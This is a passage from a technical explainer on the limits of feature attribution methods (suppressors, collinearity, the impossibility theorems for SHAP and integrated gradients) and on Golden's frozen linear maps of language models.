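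*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes two practical consequences. A feature may get a non-zero score only because the model uses it to remove related variance from other features. Advice on how to change a prediction may also involve a suppressor, which has no effect on the real outcome. In the lending example, entering a larger x2 while leaving x1 unchanged would lower the predicted delay without making anyone pay sooner.

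Patterns can't simply replace coefficients, because they don't show which features the model uses. Suppose the data contain a third column, x3, equal to s plus unrelated noise. A model that computes x1 − x2 ignores x3, yet x3's pattern value is 1 because x3 varies with s. A lender checking whether a model relies on a leaked or spurious column therefore needs the coefficient, while someone studying what distinguishes late payers may find the pattern more useful. It is hard to say how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends testing methods on realistic simulated data from the same field.

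A local linear summary can also mislead when two columns carry nearly the same information. If a lender has credit scores from two agencies, one network may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. A ranking of the columns by importance must change between the networks to be faithful to both, so a stable ranking is wrong about at least one. Leaving the two columns tied would make the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. Exact coefficients are faithful to the network they come from, so their ranking is likely to change after retraining.

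### What complete attribution scores can't settle

A lender may want to know whether raising one feature would raise or lower a prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of attribution methods can't answer this reliably without further assumptions about the model. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, and its members have two properties:

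- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that it would get if its function were the whole model.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem, because completeness alone then determines the score. Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0:

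| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The first two models have the same score, but increasing x raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The first and third models are identical for every x above 0.5, yet one has a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. In the small network, integrated gradients and the local coefficient of x1 differ in sign for the same reason.

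The general proof works in much the same way. Choose any behaviour for the model within an interval around the input, and choose any score. Then bend the function outside the interval until the score comes out as chosen. This requires two assumptions:

1. The baseline lies at least partly outside the interval. For SHAP, a single training example out there is enough.
2. The available models include functions that follow the chosen behaviour inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

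An analyst might use a rule to decide from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls with the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any such rule, the lowest chance of being right about a rising model and the lowest chance of being right about a falling one add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all. To show why this matters, they give the example of a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

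The theorem describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data may not contain such bends, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages over simple models. For example, if f(x) = a·x² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, then at x = 1 the score is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31 per cent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues' general claim that the signs differ at least a quarter of the time does not hold for every baseline it covers. If the baseline is fixed at 0.9, for example, the signs differ less than 1 per cent of the time.

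They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They used attribution methods to judge whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10 per cent of its range, gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

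The first task was somewhat unfair to integrated gradients. The researchers read a high score as a sign that raising the feature raises the output, but the score also depends on whether the feature is above or below its baseline. Dividing the score by the difference between the feature and its baseline gives the average slope along the line from baseline to input, a more sensible guide. This may explain why a baseline of minimum values, which no feature can be far below, generally worked better than a baseline of averages. The theorem still holds because it covers every possible rule, including this division.

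The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they are not complete. An analyst can still use a local gradient to tell whether a sufficiently small change in a feature will raise or lower the output. For a ReLU network, the region margin shows how small the change has to be, which the gradient alone does not.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model responds to ten features, with sensitivity above 90 per cent and no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. When only one feature of a ReLU network changes, ExactLine avoids sampling. The output along that line is a series of straight pieces, so its highest and lowest values must lie at the ends or at the switching points.

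These results also suggest that instability in an explanation isn't always a flaw. The third model in the table has its lowest output at x = 0.5, and the output rises as x moves slightly away from that point in either direction. Correct advice on how to raise the output must therefore switch from lowering x to raising x at 0.5, where the slope changes sign. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues (2022) that methods with continuous scores can fail near a decision boundary for a similar reason.

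### Frozen maps of language models

Region displays depend on units that are either on or off. The language models Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 use smooth activation functions instead, such as

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid rises gradually from 0 to 1, so a unit has no boundary at which it switches and no area in which its formula stays fixed. Two other parts of these models are also nonlinear: attention, which combines information from different words using softmax weights, and normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its spread.

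A gradient can be just as useful without exact linear regions. Among the location encoders, the Jacobian matched the measured response more closely in the smooth ones than in the ReLU ones. A smooth function bends everywhere but may bend very little over a short distance.

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, obtains a linear map that reproduces a language model's output for one input exactly, apart from rounding. Each of the nonlinear operations has the form A(x)·x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input. The method has three steps:

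1. Run the model on a text and record every multiplier, including the sigmoids, the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation.
2. Hold these multipliers fixed and compute the Jacobian of what remains, which is linear. This gives one matrix for each token, the word or part of a word that the model takes as a unit.
3. Multiply each matrix by the vector that represents its token, and add up the results.

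The sum matched the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models with up to 14 billion weights. The method works only if the model's linear layers have no biases, which is true of many open models. For an eight-token text, it took about 10 seconds on the smaller Llama model and 20 on the largest Qwen model.

Golden calls the result "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear, and a single Swish unit shows the difference. At z = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so freezing it gives the map 0.88·z, which correctly outputs 1.76. At z = −2 the same map gives −1.76, but the unit's output is −0.24. The map is wrong even for tiny changes around z = 2, where the true slope is 1.09, not 0.88. The extra 0.21 comes from the change in the sigmoid, which the frozen map ignores.

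A ReLU unit multiplies its input by 0 or 1, and this multiplier stays the same until the unit switches. In a ReLU network without biases, one set of coefficients therefore both reproduces the output and predicts the effect of small changes to the input. In a language model, the ordinary Jacobian still predicts the effect of small changes, but multiplying it by the input does not reproduce the output. The frozen map does reproduce it, but does not necessarily predict what happens when the input changes.

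Exact reconstruction at a single point is also a weak test, because many linear maps can pass it. For example, the product x1·x2 equals 6 at (2, 3). Freezing x1 gives the map 2·x2, and freezing x2 gives 3·x1. Both are exact there, but the first gives all the weight to x2 and the second gives it all to x1. Some activation functions in language models multiply two terms that both depend on the input, and Golden has to choose which one to freeze. Freezing the attention weights likewise leaves out any effect a word has by changing how much attention the model gives to other words.

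An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), replies that nearby inputs matter less for language models, because text consists of separate tokens and there is no obvious reason to explore the space between them. This is a fair point about tiny changes, but people who debug a language model often want to know what would happen if one word were different, and replacing a word usually moves the input much further. The frozen map can't be used to predict the result of that replacement either, and Golden says it has to be recomputed for every new text.

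The map may still help describe a single prediction. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix. Some correspond to words in the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and others to plausible next words, such as "most" and "first".

Golden also tried using a frozen map to change what a model writes. He took the map for "The Golden Gate" from an intermediate layer and applied it while a model continued other texts. One Qwen model then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge when completing a sentence about a painting, and a Llama model placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon. These pilot results, from three examples, suggest that the map carries the concept into other texts, but they don't test whether it can predict how the unaltered model would respond to those texts.
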